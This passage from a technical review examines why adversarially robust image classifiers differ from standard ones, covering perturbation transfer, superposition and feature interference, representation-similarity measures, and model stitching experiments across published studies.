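| Settings such as the learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training method, such as data alterations or type of supervision | 26% | 31% |
| Architecture (average over all 69) | 15% | 15% |

The general type of architecture, such as convolutional network or transformer, mattered most, and the design of the input layer was also important. These are standard networks, so the results show how large a difference between architectures robust training would have to remove for architecture to matter little. The score is less suited to robust networks, because an attack may not fully succeed even on the network it targets.

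Li and colleagues reached a different ranking. In their tests, perturbations transferred well between architectures trained to label images but poorly between objectives, even with the same architecture. The two studies covered different ranges of architectures and objectives. Li and colleagues compared three convolutional architectures. Hwang and colleagues included transformers and other designs, but many of their training methods still had labeling as the objective. Both objective and architecture evidently affect which fragile features a standard network learns.

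### Why transfer peaks at slight robustness

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested whether perturbations transfer from robust networks to standard ones. They made the perturbations for ResNet-50 networks trained with different L2 values of ε, and gave them all the same L-infinity limit of 16. A perturbation counted as successful only if the standard network gave the intended label out of 1,000. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, and suggests that both networks use similar information in the same way.

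| Standard network tested | Source ε of 0 | Source ε of 0.1 | Source ε of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 (second version) | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Perturbations made for a slightly robust network fooled every standard network in the table more often than perturbations made for another standard network did. The success rate peaked at a source ε of about 0.1 for the convolutional networks and at higher values for the transformer and CLIP.

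Two networks could give the same wrong label because they share just a few very fragile features. To test for broader overlap, Springer and colleagues inverted images through the source network under the same limit. They then measured the cosine similarity between the second network's representations of each inverted image and its target.

| Standard network tested | ε of 0 | ε of 0.1 | ε of 1 | ε of 3 | ε of 5 |
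|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 | 0.112 | 0.074 |
| Vision transformer | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.086 |

The cosines rise and fall in the same way. They are low when the source network is standard, so Springer and colleagues conclude that standard networks may share only a few features, even when perturbations transfer between them. This conclusion qualifies the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, in which any two networks tend to learn similar non-robust features.

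The rise before this peak suggests that robust and non-robust features are entangled, meaning that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the larger patterns that robust features detect. For example, a robust feature might respond to a dog's whole face and a non-robust one to the texture of its nose. If the two kinds of features were separate properties of an image, a more robust source would rely less on the fragile features that standard networks use, so its perturbations should transfer less from the start.

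Suppose the face has ten such parts, and each standard network relies on three chosen at random. A perturbation made for one network changes its three parts, and on average another network relies on only 0.9 of these. A slightly robust network cannot depend on so few fragile parts and has to use most of the face. A perturbation made for it changes all ten parts, including every part that any standard network uses. Under an L-infinity limit, changing more parts does not weaken the change to each one. As ε grows further, the source network stops using the small parts, so its perturbations no longer change them and transfer to standard networks falls. The same reasoning fits the asymmetric overlap that Jones and colleagues found between robust and standard networks.

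*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, tests entanglement more directly. They trained networks on perturbed images with random or shifted labels, so that mainly non-robust features were useful. They tested these networks on images inverted through robust networks, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, the networks should do no better than guessing, and those trained on shifted labels should do worse than guessing.

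With random labels, they were 21% to 23% accurate on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. With shifted labels, which control for leakage, they were 11% to 14% accurate. The evidence is clearer on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%. Accuracy there was 24% to 31% with random labels and 22% to 24% with shifted ones. These ranges cover inversion through networks with ε from 1/16 to 1.

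Crawford and colleagues found that the inverted images still contain non-robust features, which one could raise as an objection. But if inverting an image through a robust network also restores fragile patterns for the right class, that is a sign of entanglement, and they cite it as one. It also complicates the idea that robust training acts as a filter, because training may remove a network's reliance on the nose alone while the nose still contributes to the feature that detects the face.

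The fall at high robustness could have a simpler cause. The representations of strongly robust networks are hard to change, so a limited perturbation may not bring the source's own representation all the way to the target, leaving less to transfer. Springer and colleagues also used only ResNet-50 as the source, so the best value of ε may differ for other architectures.

The fall is only in overlap with standard networks. Springer and colleagues found that perturbations made for standard networks did not transfer to networks trained with an ε of 3, but transfer succeeded substantially more often as the source network became more robust. Robust networks can therefore become more similar to each other while becoming less similar to standard ones. This fits the filter account, but it is further evidence against Jones's statement that greater robustness makes a network more similar to every other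 network.

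## The view that robust training reduces interference between features

The filter account attributes fragility to faint patterns in the data, while Gorton and Lewis attribute it to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Small changes to many unrelated features can then add up to a large false signal in a feature that matters. If this is why networks are vulnerable, robust training should reduce superposition.

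### How overlapping features interfere

A layer with n units has n dimensions, so at most n feature directions can be at right angles to one another. On a flat sheet of paper, two arrows can be at right angles, but a third must overlap with at least one of them. In hundreds of dimensions, there is also room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles, so a network can store many extra features if small overlaps do little harm. Even the final classifier can have more labels than dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet labels from a 512-dimensional representation.

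Suppose that feature i has activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1. The representation h is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its activation. To read feature j, the next layer computes a weighted sum of h with vⱼ as the weights:

$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. Each remaining term is interference from another feature, equal to that feature's activation multiplied by its overlap with feature j. Interference stays small on ordinary images because most features are absent from any one image. The next layer can also subtract a constant and replace negative results with zero, which removes weak false signals.

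For example, suppose 100 other features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, and the next layer subtracts 0.3. If an ordinary image contains two of these other features, each with an activation of 1, the interference is 0.2 and the output is zero. If an attacker then shifts every feature by up to 0.05, the readout of the target could move by 0.05 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.55, compared with only 0.05 if the features did not overlap. This is enough to pass the 0.3 threshold, even though no single feature has changed much.

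The gain is much smaller if the attacker has to divide an L2 budget among the features. With a total budget of 0.05, the readout moves by at most 0.05 × √(1 + 100 × 0.1²), or about 0.07. Interference then multiplies the attacker's effect by about 1.4 instead of 11. When k features spread evenly over n dimensions, this factor is √(k/n), so it doubles when the number of features per dimension quadruples.

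Both calculations let the attacker move features directly, but a real attacker changes pixels. The earlier layers determine how many features a small pixel change can move at once. Gorton and Lewis argue that the damage builds up with depth, since false signals in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can interfere again.

### Changing superposition in toy models

Nobody knows all the features of a full-size network, so the clearest tests use toy models, tiny networks trained on artificial data. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave each network a list of feature values, most of them zero, and trained it to pass the list through a narrower layer and then rebuild it. A network without superposition rebuilds the first feature from that feature alone, with weights such as (1, 0, 0, 0). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, 0.1, −0.1,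 0.1), and the small extra weights let an attacker alter the rebuilt feature by changing the other features. More training data would not necessarily help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data.

Elhage and colleagues tested the networks with L2 perturbations a tenth as large as the average input. Gradient descent worked poorly for finding attacks because most outputs were zero and did not respond to small changes, so they calculated the best attack on each feature directly. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They noted that a network without superposition stores fewer features, which would explain why robust networks are less accurate. They hesitated to say how far this applies to real networks, since other theories explain adversarial perturbations without superposition.

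Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was present, from every input to about a tenth of inputs. Networks store more features when features are rare, because overlapping features are then seldom present together. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, and the correlation was about 0.99 under the attack Elhage and colleagues had used.

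Vulnerability to a gradient attack dipped once, where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. If two features point in opposite directions, activating one gives the other a negative readout, which the network replaces with zero. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features overlap as well as how many there are.

Changing how often features occur also changes the data the networks are tested on. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the effect look smaller, because fewer outputs respond to small changes when an input has fewer active features.

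Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment by training the toy models on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given feature frequency, the robust models stored fewer features per dimension than the standard ones. In the pair of models they show in detail, the average overlap between different features was about half as large in the robust model. Attacks activated many overlapping features at once in the standard model but few in the robust one.

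This second experiment shows that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models, but it does not show that this reduction makes them robust. Adversarial training could also lower vulnerability in other ways. Many of the robust models were less vulnerable than their number of features per dimension would suggest, which Gorton and Lewis attribute to differences in how the features are arranged.

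### Which features disappear

The interference and filter accounts may describe the same process. In Elimadi (2026), *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, toy models of the same size store fewer features after adversarial training because they drop the fragile ones. The main experiment had 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2. The robust model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four feature frequencies, while the standard model dropped no features at the two lowest frequencies.

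On this explanation, robust training first filters out fragile features, and superposition falls because the network has fewer features left to store. But the experiment's design makes this result almost inevitable. The strong features dominate the input, so an attack a tenth the size of the average input has a size of about 1, around five times the largest value a weak feature can take. A network under attack can therefore learn little about the weak features. The experiment does not test whether a network would drop a strong feature that overlaps badly with others, or keep a weak one that has a dimension to itself.

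Ilyas and colleagues define a fragile feature by how it behaves in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that fragility depends on how a network stores the feature, so the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that affect a decision, and fragile in one where it interferes with those directions.

### Evidence from full-size networks

For real networks, researchers estimate features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network with many hidden units that learns to rebuild another network's activations while keeping only a few of its own units active. Ideally, each hidden unit corresponds to one feature.

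Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that had been robustly trained on ImageNet with L2 values of ε from 0 to 5. With the same number of active units, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with more features, and more of them active on each image, should be harder to reconstruct. They say they cannot think of another cause, but the activations of robust networks may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much their features overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also warn in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that nobody has tested for confounding factors in this measure.

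Attacked images also activate more of the autoencoder's units. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active units rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. Interference would have this effect, but so might any strong attack that changes many features directly. The autoencoders were also trained on ordinary activations, so some of the extra units could be active because the activations from attacked images are unusual.

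Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase the number of features. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by how evenly the network uses them. With pᵢ as feature i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation count as 4. If one has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, the four together count as about 1.2. Dividing this count, F, by the number of units in the layer gives the measure of superposition.

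The effect of adversarial training on the number of features depended on task difficulty and network size. The effective number of features up to doubled on tasks with two classes, but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Narrow networks lost features and wide ones gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the late layers increased up to fourfold. This increase disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without spare capacity must lose some.

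These results do not necessarily contradict those of Gorton and Lewis, since ImageNet is a much harder task for a ResNet-18 than CIFAR-10 and should therefore lead to fewer features. They do count against the idea that robust training always reduces superposition. However, an even spread of activation is not the same as overlap, and a network could use more features yet arrange them to interfere less where it matters. Neither measure captures interference directly, and Shi and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear how common this source of vulnerability is in deep networks.

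### How overlaps determine the best attack

Stevinson and colleagues avoided having to find features by studying the final classifier, where each class has a known direction, given by the weights used to compute that class's score. They began with an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class.

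Let E be the weights that produce the representation, and let w_s and w_t be the directions of the correct class and the class the attacker wants. The gap between their scores is (w_t − w_s) · E(x + δ). The original input x is fixed, so the attacker can only change the part that depends on δ. Under an L2 limit, the best perturbation points the same way as the weights on δ:

$$\delta^*=\epsilon\,\frac{E^{\top}(w_t-w_s)}{\|E^{\top}(w_t-w_s)\|_2}$$

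In the trained networks, evidence for a class moved the representation almost exactly along that class's direction. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for any class c in proportion to the overlap between w_c and w_t − w_s, even if c is neither the correct class s nor the target t.

One of their examples uses two networks that represent three classes, here called cat, toucan and goldfish, in two dimensions. In both networks, cat is at (1, 0) and toucan is at (0, 1). The table shows the best perturbation for turning a cat into a toucan, before scaling to size ε.

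| Network | Goldfish direction | Change in cat evidence | Change in toucan evidence | Change in goldfish evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.71, 0.71) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| B | (0.71, −0.71) | −1 | +1 | −1.41 |

In network A, goldfish evidence adds equally to the scores for cat and toucan, so changing it doesn't affect the gap between them. In network B, goldfish evidence raises the cat score and lowers the toucan score, so the attacker removes it. The best attack of size ε moves the gap by 1.41ε in A and 2ε in B. The attack made for B moves the gap in A by only ε, 71% as much as the best attack on A.

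Attacks found by PGD closely matched those predicted by the formula. The cosine similarity between them was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This match is weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability, because a gradient-based search should find nearly the best attack on a linear network whether or not its features overlap.

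Two controls are more informative. In the first, the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became orthogonal, and all 1,000 attacks failed. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing which class truly had the most evidence, which is impossible when the network uses all the evidence without interference. In the second, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay orthogonal to the others, and attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

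With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Part of this fall may come from the task itself, since adding classes can narrow the gap in evidence between the top two.

### Shared interference without robustness

The arrangement of features depends partly on the data. When the evidence for different classes was unrelated, networks with different initializations arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When pairs of classes tended to have evidence at the same time, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbors often had evidence at the same time, there was little freedom in how to arrange them, and 98% transferred. In networks with six classes and two dimensions, the correlation between the overlaps in different networks rose from 0.18 to 0.47 to 0.92 across the three kinds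 of data.

The most similar networks in this experiment were also the most easily fooled by the same attacks. Stevinson and colleagues prove that two of these networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have exactly the same best attacks. Ilyas and colleagues explain the transfer of attacks between networks by the fragile features they share. In this experiment, the networks share a pattern of interference, which can lead to transfer even if every feature is sound on its own.

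Standard image classifiers also share interference patterns. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (also photographs in ten classes) and Tiny-ImageNet. The overlaps between class directions had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across networks with different initializations. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, ended up close together. These standard networks share interference patterns and are still vulnerable, so similarity between networks can't be what makes them robust. This is compatible with the modified universality hypothesis, which is only that robustness leads to similarity.

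Stevinson and colleagues used the same networks to test how much interference in the classifier matters. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the change in pixels pushed toward each class, then correlated this with the pattern predicted from the class directions. They left out the correct class and the class the attack led to, because including them would have inflated the result. The table shows the averages for CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity ε of 2 brightness steps.

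| Dimensions before the classifier | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with predicted pattern | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Interference in the classifier clearly shapes attacks on narrow networks, but removing most of it barely improved accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack was about 20% of ordinary accuracy with two dimensions and 15% with ten. The wide networks must have had another weakness, perhaps interference in earlier layers or something unrelated to superposition. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They suggest that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so interference may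 dominate only where a network is short of capacity.

The pattern can appear without a narrow layer. In vision transformers that lacked one, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) reduced the number of directions holding 95% of the representation's variation from 29 to 6. The correlation between the attacks and the predicted pattern rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The shared pattern also depends on how the networks were trained. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on about 15 million photographs, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the classes ended up roughly equal distances apart, in a different order for each initialization. They think the networks trained only on CIFAR-10 had similar arrangements because those networks confused the same pairs of classes. In a network that rarely confuses any classes, such confusion would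 not bring particular ones together.

### Would less superposition make networks more alike?

Two networks can store the same features and still look different because they arrange them differently. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out what this does to CKA. Let W₁ and W₂ be tables whose columns are the directions of the same k features in two networks. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, then with many images:

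$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\operatorname{tr}(G_1G_2)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(G_1^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(G_2^2)}},\qquad G_1=W_1^{\top}W_1,\quad G_2=W_2^{\top}W_2$$

Here G₁ and G₂ list the overlaps between features within each network, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If no features overlap and all directions have length 1, G₁ and G₂ are identical and CKA is 1. If the directions in both networks are instead random, CKA is about n/(n + k) for k features in layers with n dimensions. Two such networks that store the same 100 features in 20 dimensions would score about 0.17. If both dropped the same 50 features, they would score about 0.29, although they would share fewer features.

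In simulations by Liu and colleagues, pairs of networks with identical features sometimes scored lower on similarity than pairs that shared only some of their features but packed them less tightly. The rise in CKA with ε on ImageNet could therefore reflect less superposition in robust networks rather than more shared features. Feature directions in real networks aren't random, as seen in the transformers trained on CIFAR-10, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

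Superposition could lower STIR, the score for shared invariance, in a similar way. In network A above, lowering the cat and toucan activations by 1 and raising the goldfish activation by 1.41 leaves the representation unchanged, because the three changes cancel. In network B, the same change moves the representation by a distance of 2. The two networks have the same features but are invariant to different combinations of changes in them. Without superposition, changes to different features could not cancel, so networks with the same features would be invariant to the same changes.

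The results on different datasets fit this explanation loosely. On ImageNet, where the autoencoder results suggest that robust networks have less superposition, Klabunde and colleagues found more similar representations on all four of their measures. On CIFAR-10, where Bereska and colleagues found a higher number of effective features in the late layers of a robust ResNet-18, similarity rose clearly on only one of the four. With only two datasets, and different networks in each study, the match could easily be a coincidence.

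No published study appears to have tested directly whether robust networks become more alike because they have less superposition. The closest work compares standard networks before and after separating their features with sparse autoencoders. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, found that separating the features typically raised similarity scores in toy models and also raised them for image networks.

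Liu and colleagues found the same for most pairs of layers they compared from CLIP and DINO, another family of image networks. But they trained each pair of autoencoders partly to predict one network's activations from the other's, and this training accounts for some of the improvement. Autoencoders trained on the same data can also find different features, which makes any comparison between networks less certain.

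This view could be tested directly by training sparse autoencoders on several networks at each level of ε, then comparing the networks' raw activations and their separated features. If only the similarity of the raw activations rose with ε, less superposition would be the more likely explanation. If the separated features also became more similar, robust training would probably be causing networks to share more features.

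## Which layers of robust and standard networks are interchangeable

Robust training could change every layer of a network or only some of them. If robust and standard networks compute the same things at the same layers, matching layers should be interchangeable. Similarity scores suggest that the networks differ at almost every depth, yet exchanging layers often works. Much of this disagreement arises because the two tests define a match differently.

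### Comparing every pair of layers

In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) calculated CKA between all pairs of layers on ordinary images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet: ImageNette, which is easy, and ImageWoof, whose classes are all dog breeds. The robust networks were trained with an L-infinity ε of 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and 4 on the other two datasets.

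In the standard networks, nearby layers formed blocks, with high similarity inside each block and low similarity outside it. In the robust networks, the blocks nearly vanished, and even layers far apart were similar. The effect grew as ε rose from 2 to 16 and was slightly stronger in narrow networks. Procrustes similarity and a third measure showed the same pattern in ResNet-18. Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that the layers of a robust network are less specialized, perhaps because withstanding attacks takes up much of the network's capacity.

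It is less clear what the pattern means. A few dominant images can cause high CKA among the layers of a large network, so the blocks of similar layers in standard networks may not reflect specialization at all. These networks also have shortcut connections, so distant layers will look alike if the residual blocks between them add little, even when those small additions matter for the final label.

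Robust and standard networks had low CKA on all three datasets when compared directly. Robust networks trained against L2 and L-infinity attacks were about as similar to each other as two networks trained against the same attack. Plain adversarial training and TRADES also produced very similar representations.

Among robust networks of different widths, early layers were similar and late layers varied, while standard networks showed the opposite trend. In the STIR results of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, robust networks shared invariances almost equally at every layer. But Nanda and colleagues compared networks of the same width, and two networks can be invariant to the same changes while arranging their representations differently.

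Wide networks may also end up with different late layers partly because they memorize more of their training images. The widest robust network was 98.9% accurate on attacked training images and 48.9% on attacked test images, compared with 50.9% and 42.9% for the narrowest. Cianfarani and colleagues found that early layers settled within the first few epochs, while later layers kept changing as the network began to overfit.

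### Where an attack changes the representation

Another way to locate robustness is to compare a network's representations of ordinary images with its representations of the attacked versions. In Cianfarani and colleagues' standard networks, the two stayed similar through the early layers, up to a third of the network, then diverged until CKA was near zero at the end. In robust networks, they stayed similar until roughly the last ten layers.

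Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, studied ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three objectives: ordinary labeling, contrastive learning without labels, and contrastive learning that treats images with the same label as matches. Training against larger perturbations (higher ε) made the representations of ordinary and attacked images more similar, especially in the later layers. Networks trained adversarially with label-free contrastive learning still had a dip in similarity in the middle layers. Further adversarial training with labels reduced the dip and made the networks more robust.

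Ghofrani and colleagues also compared networks trained with different objectives and found that adversarial training made them more alike. They interpret this as convergence toward a universal set of representations. But they describe the representations they compared as adversarial, meaning that they come from attacked images. Attacks badly distort the later layers of a standard network, so part of the increase in similarity may occur only because attacks no longer make the representations diverge.

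Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, concluded that the early layers of a standard network need to change to make it robust. They retrained parts of VGG and ResNet networks while keeping the rest fixed. On CIFAR-10, retraining a standard network's early layers against attacks made it robust, but retraining only its late layers did not. Retraining the first two of a robust network's six parts in the ordinary way removed its robustness and hardly affected its accuracy on unaltered images.

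Siddiqui and Breuel found that in ResNet-18, the benefit of retraining more layers leveled off after about the first seven. On ImageNet, where they tested only a ResNet-50 trained against a one-step attack, the middle layers mattered too. They write that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness. The ImageNet result supports this only if "early" includes much of the network.

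They also plotted activations from ordinary and attacked images in two dimensions. In a standard ResNet-50, the two groups already differed after the first of four blocks and barely overlapped after the last. In a robust network, they overlapped closely throughout.

The two sets of findings are compatible if small early changes grow in later layers. Suppose an attack changes the representation by 1% of its size after the first block, and each of the next six blocks doubles the relative change. The change reaches 64% by the end, but CKA after the first block is still close to 1. CKA can also miss changes along directions where activations normally vary little, while methods that plot activations in two dimensions can exaggerate small differences. So the layer where an attack becomes obvious may not be the one that training has to change.

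Early layers also seem to matter because, according to Siddiqui and Breuel, attacks on a standard network create activations that ordinary images never produce and that later layers cannot classify consistently. This fits the filter account, because an attack that flips a faint pattern but leaves the large one unchanged creates a combination of features rare in photographs. Attacks that still succeed on a robust network seem to produce activations more like those of ordinary images from another class.

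Differences in early layers are a poor guide to whether attacks transfer. Cianfarani and colleagues ran attacks made for a wide robust network through other networks. In standard networks, the resulting representations diverged from the source network's right after the input layer. The researchers attribute the attacks' poor transfer to this divergence in standard networks, which stayed 73% to 79% accurate under attack. But these networks were 91% to 95% accurate on unaltered images, so they lost about 16 to 18 percentage points. Other robust networks lost about 18 to 23 points to the same attacks, even though their early layers were much more similar to the source's.

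### Exchanging layers for ordinary accuracy

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, tested interchangeability directly by stitching networks together. Most of their experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, cut after each of the eight blocks. The sender supplied the early blocks and the receiver supplied the late ones. The table shows the main networks' accuracy before stitching, with attacks at an L-infinity ε of 8 brightness steps.

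| Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network 1 | 84.59% | 56.66% |
| Robust network 2 | 80.24% | 52.07% |
| Standard network 1 | 90.67% | 0% |
| Standard network 2 | 93.66% | 0% |

When the stitching layer was trained to label ordinary images correctly, every combination of robust and standard networks worked at every cut. Stitching standard network 1 to robust network 1, in either order, gave accuracies on ordinary images between those of the two original networks (84.59% and 90.67%). Stitching the two robust networks together gave higher accuracy on these images than either had alone.

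Robust accuracy, by contrast, disappeared when a standard sender supplied more than the first few blocks. With a robust sender and a standard receiver, it remained only if the cut was near the output. Even when both networks were robust, it disappeared if the cut was in the first half.

To check whether that last result means that two robust networks have incompatible early layers, Balogh and Jelasity stitched a robust network to itself, where the best match is to pass the activations on unchanged. Robust accuracy still fell and ordinary accuracy rose. The loss therefore came from the stitching layer, which had learned to exploit some fragile information that the robust network evidently still carries but normally makes little use of.

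### Exchanging layers for robust accuracy

A fairer test of robustness trains the stitching layer against attacks too. With h as the combined network and T as the stitching layer, Balogh and Jelasity minimized a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss under attack:

$$\min_T\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(h_T(x),y)+\alpha\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(h_T(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

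The weight α sets the share of attacked images. The table describes the results when it was 0.5.

| Sender | Receiver | Cut near the input | Cut near the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| robust | robust | keeps ordinary and robust accuracy | keeps ordinary and robust accuracy |
| standard | robust | keeps ordinary accuracy and some robust accuracy | keeps only ordinary accuracy |
| robust | standard | loses some ordinary accuracy and most robust accuracy | keeps ordinary and robust accuracy |
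| standard | standard | loses ordinary accuracy and stays vulnerable | keeps only ordinary accuracy |

Two robust networks were compatible at every depth. A robust and a standard network were compatible only when the robust one supplied nearly all the layers, though combining them partly worked when the standard one supplied just the first few. Balogh and Jelasity found similar patterns in three other architectures and on images of handwritten digits, house numbers and clothing.

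When α was 1, so that the stitching layer was trained only on attacked images, the difficult combinations failed by putting most images into a single class. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that always predicts the same class is 10% accurate however strong the attack is. A low but nonzero robust accuracy can therefore result from this failure rather than from partly matching features.

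The failures also have a simpler cause than a difference in features. If an attack makes a standard sender's activations for a cat match its usual activations for a deer, no later layer can tell the two apart. If the sender is robust but supplies only the first block or two, the standard layers after the cut can still amplify small changes. In both cases the experiment shows which part of a network is vulnerable to attack, but it is weaker evidence about whether the networks would use the same features without an attack.

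### Why late layers are easy to exchange

Balogh and Jelasity attribute the success of stitching near the output to clustering. Early layers depend heavily on what the images look like, but late layers in any classifier group images by class. Their plots show clearer groups toward the output in both robust and standard networks. A stitching layer then only has to move each group to the right place, as in the experiments of Smith and colleagues.

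Suppose a robust sender's activations for cats and deer form two groups 2 units apart, and an attack can move an image's activations by only 0.2. Almost any late layers that separate the groups will classify the attacked image correctly, whether or not they come from a robust network. If the attack can move a standard sender's activations by 2 instead, a cat's activations can land among those for deer, and even robust late layers will misclassify the image.

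If late layers mainly sort groups, they should be interchangeable even between networks trained on different images. Balogh and Jelasity stitched CIFAR-10 networks to a network trained on house numbers, which also has ten classes. Replacing the last few layers of a CIFAR-10 network with those of the house-number network preserved accuracy on CIFAR-10, and this worked better when the CIFAR-10 network was robust.

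They also reconstructed images by inverting a network with six robust blocks followed by two standard ones. The reconstructions resembled the original photographs at least as well as those from a fully robust network. The standard blocks passed on the detailed information from the robust ones, so the quality of the reconstructions also depended mostly on the earlier layers.

Successful stitching near the output is weak evidence that the late layers use the same features, since Smith and colleagues could also stitch well-separated groups of random numbers into a classifier. In their later paper, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to distinguish the receiving network's normal activations from those produced by a stitching layer. When the stitching layer was trained by label matching, the detectors could often separate the two completely, even when the combined network was highly accurate.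 Balogh and Jelasity now consider label matching reliable only for showing that two representations are not similar.

The original networks can disagree on labels even when their late layers are interchangeable, because the stitching layer can correct for differences like those Klabunde and colleagues found between classifiers.

### A stricter test with inverted images

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, first tried to prevent such corrections by changing the training objective. They trained the stitching layer, without labels, to reproduce the receiver's activations at the cut and in every later layer before the classifier. This avoided the collapse into a single class. When they used only attacked images and stitched a standard network into a robust one just before the classifier, accuracy was no better than chance, which revealed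 a mismatch that label matching had hidden.

In a 2026 revision, Athanasiadis and colleagues also changed the images used for training. Their "invariance-aware" stitching works as follows:

1. Invert a training photograph through the sender's layers up to the cut, starting from random pixels.
2. Run the inverted image through the complete receiver and record its response.
3. Run the same image through the sender, the stitching layer and the receiver's late layers. Adjust the stitching layer so that the response comes closer to the one recorded in step 2.
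4. After training, run ordinary test photographs through the combined network and compare its outputs with the receiver's own.

The cat detectors from earlier show why this is stricter. Suppose the sender detects only tails and the receiver only ears. On ordinary photographs, the stitching layer can copy the tail unit's activation into the ear unit. On the four images inverted through the tail network, tails and ears are no longer correlated, so the ear unit averages 0.5 whether or not an image has a tail. The stitching layer does best by outputting 0.5 every time, so the combined network can't distinguish cats from toucans. If the receiver also detected tails, its responses to the inverted images would match the sender's, and the stitching layer could learn a map that works on ordinary photographs.

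The stitching layer has to learn the receiver's response in step 2 because, if it learned the original photograph's label instead, it could connect tails with "cat" and ignore the missing ears. Athanasiadis and colleagues confirmed that label matching was still too lenient even on inverted images.

They measured the match with a score based on the two networks' probabilities. With g as the receiver's list of probabilities for an image and h as the combined network's, it is:

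$$\text{agreement}=\frac{g\cdot h}{\max(g\cdot g,\;h\cdot h)}$$

Identical lists score 1. If the receiver gives "cat" 90% and "toucan" 10%, while the combined network gives them 60% and 40%, the score is about 0.71, even though both rank "cat" first.

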